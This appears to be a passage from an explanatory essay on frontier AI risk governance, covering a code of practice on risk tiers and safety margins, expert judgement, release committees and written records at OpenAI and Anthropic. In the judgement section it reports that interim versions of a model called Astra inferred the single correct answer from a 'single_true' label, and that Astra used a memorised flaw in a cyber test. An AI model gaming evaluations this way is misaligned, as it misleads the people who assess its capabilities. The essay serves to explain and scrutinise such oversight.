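For each such risk, developers must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. They may also use other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be a level that the model hasn't yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, developers can use other criteria but must justify them.

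Developers must also explain why their criteria keep the risks acceptable and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. A developer may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

The code therefore requires developers to combine their findings into a conclusion about overall risk, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Either a worst-case rule or a committee's reasoned judgement could meet the requirement. The code also doesn't set one acceptable level of risk for everyone, so two developers with identical results could set different limits and reach different verdicts. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to explain how its practices match the code and California's law.

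### Expert judgement and the written record

Experts can notice when a test score is misleading, whereas a formula would use the score as it stands. In one of the cyber tests that OpenAI describes, Astra scored 100%, but the company suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. In a biology test with one right answer among five, some interim versions of the model worked out from a label containing the words "single_true" that only one answer was right.

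Setting thresholds also requires judgement, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate them. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would form properly, below the indicative threshold of 0.600 for Critical biological capability. OpenAI chose that threshold with advice from experts and calls it preliminary. Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.500, and the committee would then have had to explain why the model was or wasn't Critical.

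A committee that relies on judgement can nearly always find a reason to release a model when it is under pressure to. If it keeps no record, outsiders can't tell whether it weighed a severe finding and accepted it for good reasons or never discussed it. The release committees that OWASP proposes for AIVSS have the same weakness. Outsiders could follow the dispute over Fable 5 only because some of the reasons became public.

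Precise commitments are much easier to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its policy had set a three-month interval, so the delay was a clear but trivial breach.

A written record can make judgement checkable without replacing it with a formula. For a finding like A, the committee could record the measured rate, how much help the answers gave, which safeguards it relied on, who disagreed, and what new evidence would change its mind. It could also predict how many successful attacks the company would detect in the first three months. If the company then found ten times as many, the committee would know its reasoning had been wrong, even if nobody had been hurt.

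The companies keep some of these records, but outsiders see only part of them. OpenAI documents the committee's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can request a summary. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. It requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that have reached its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but Anthropic may keep that review private.
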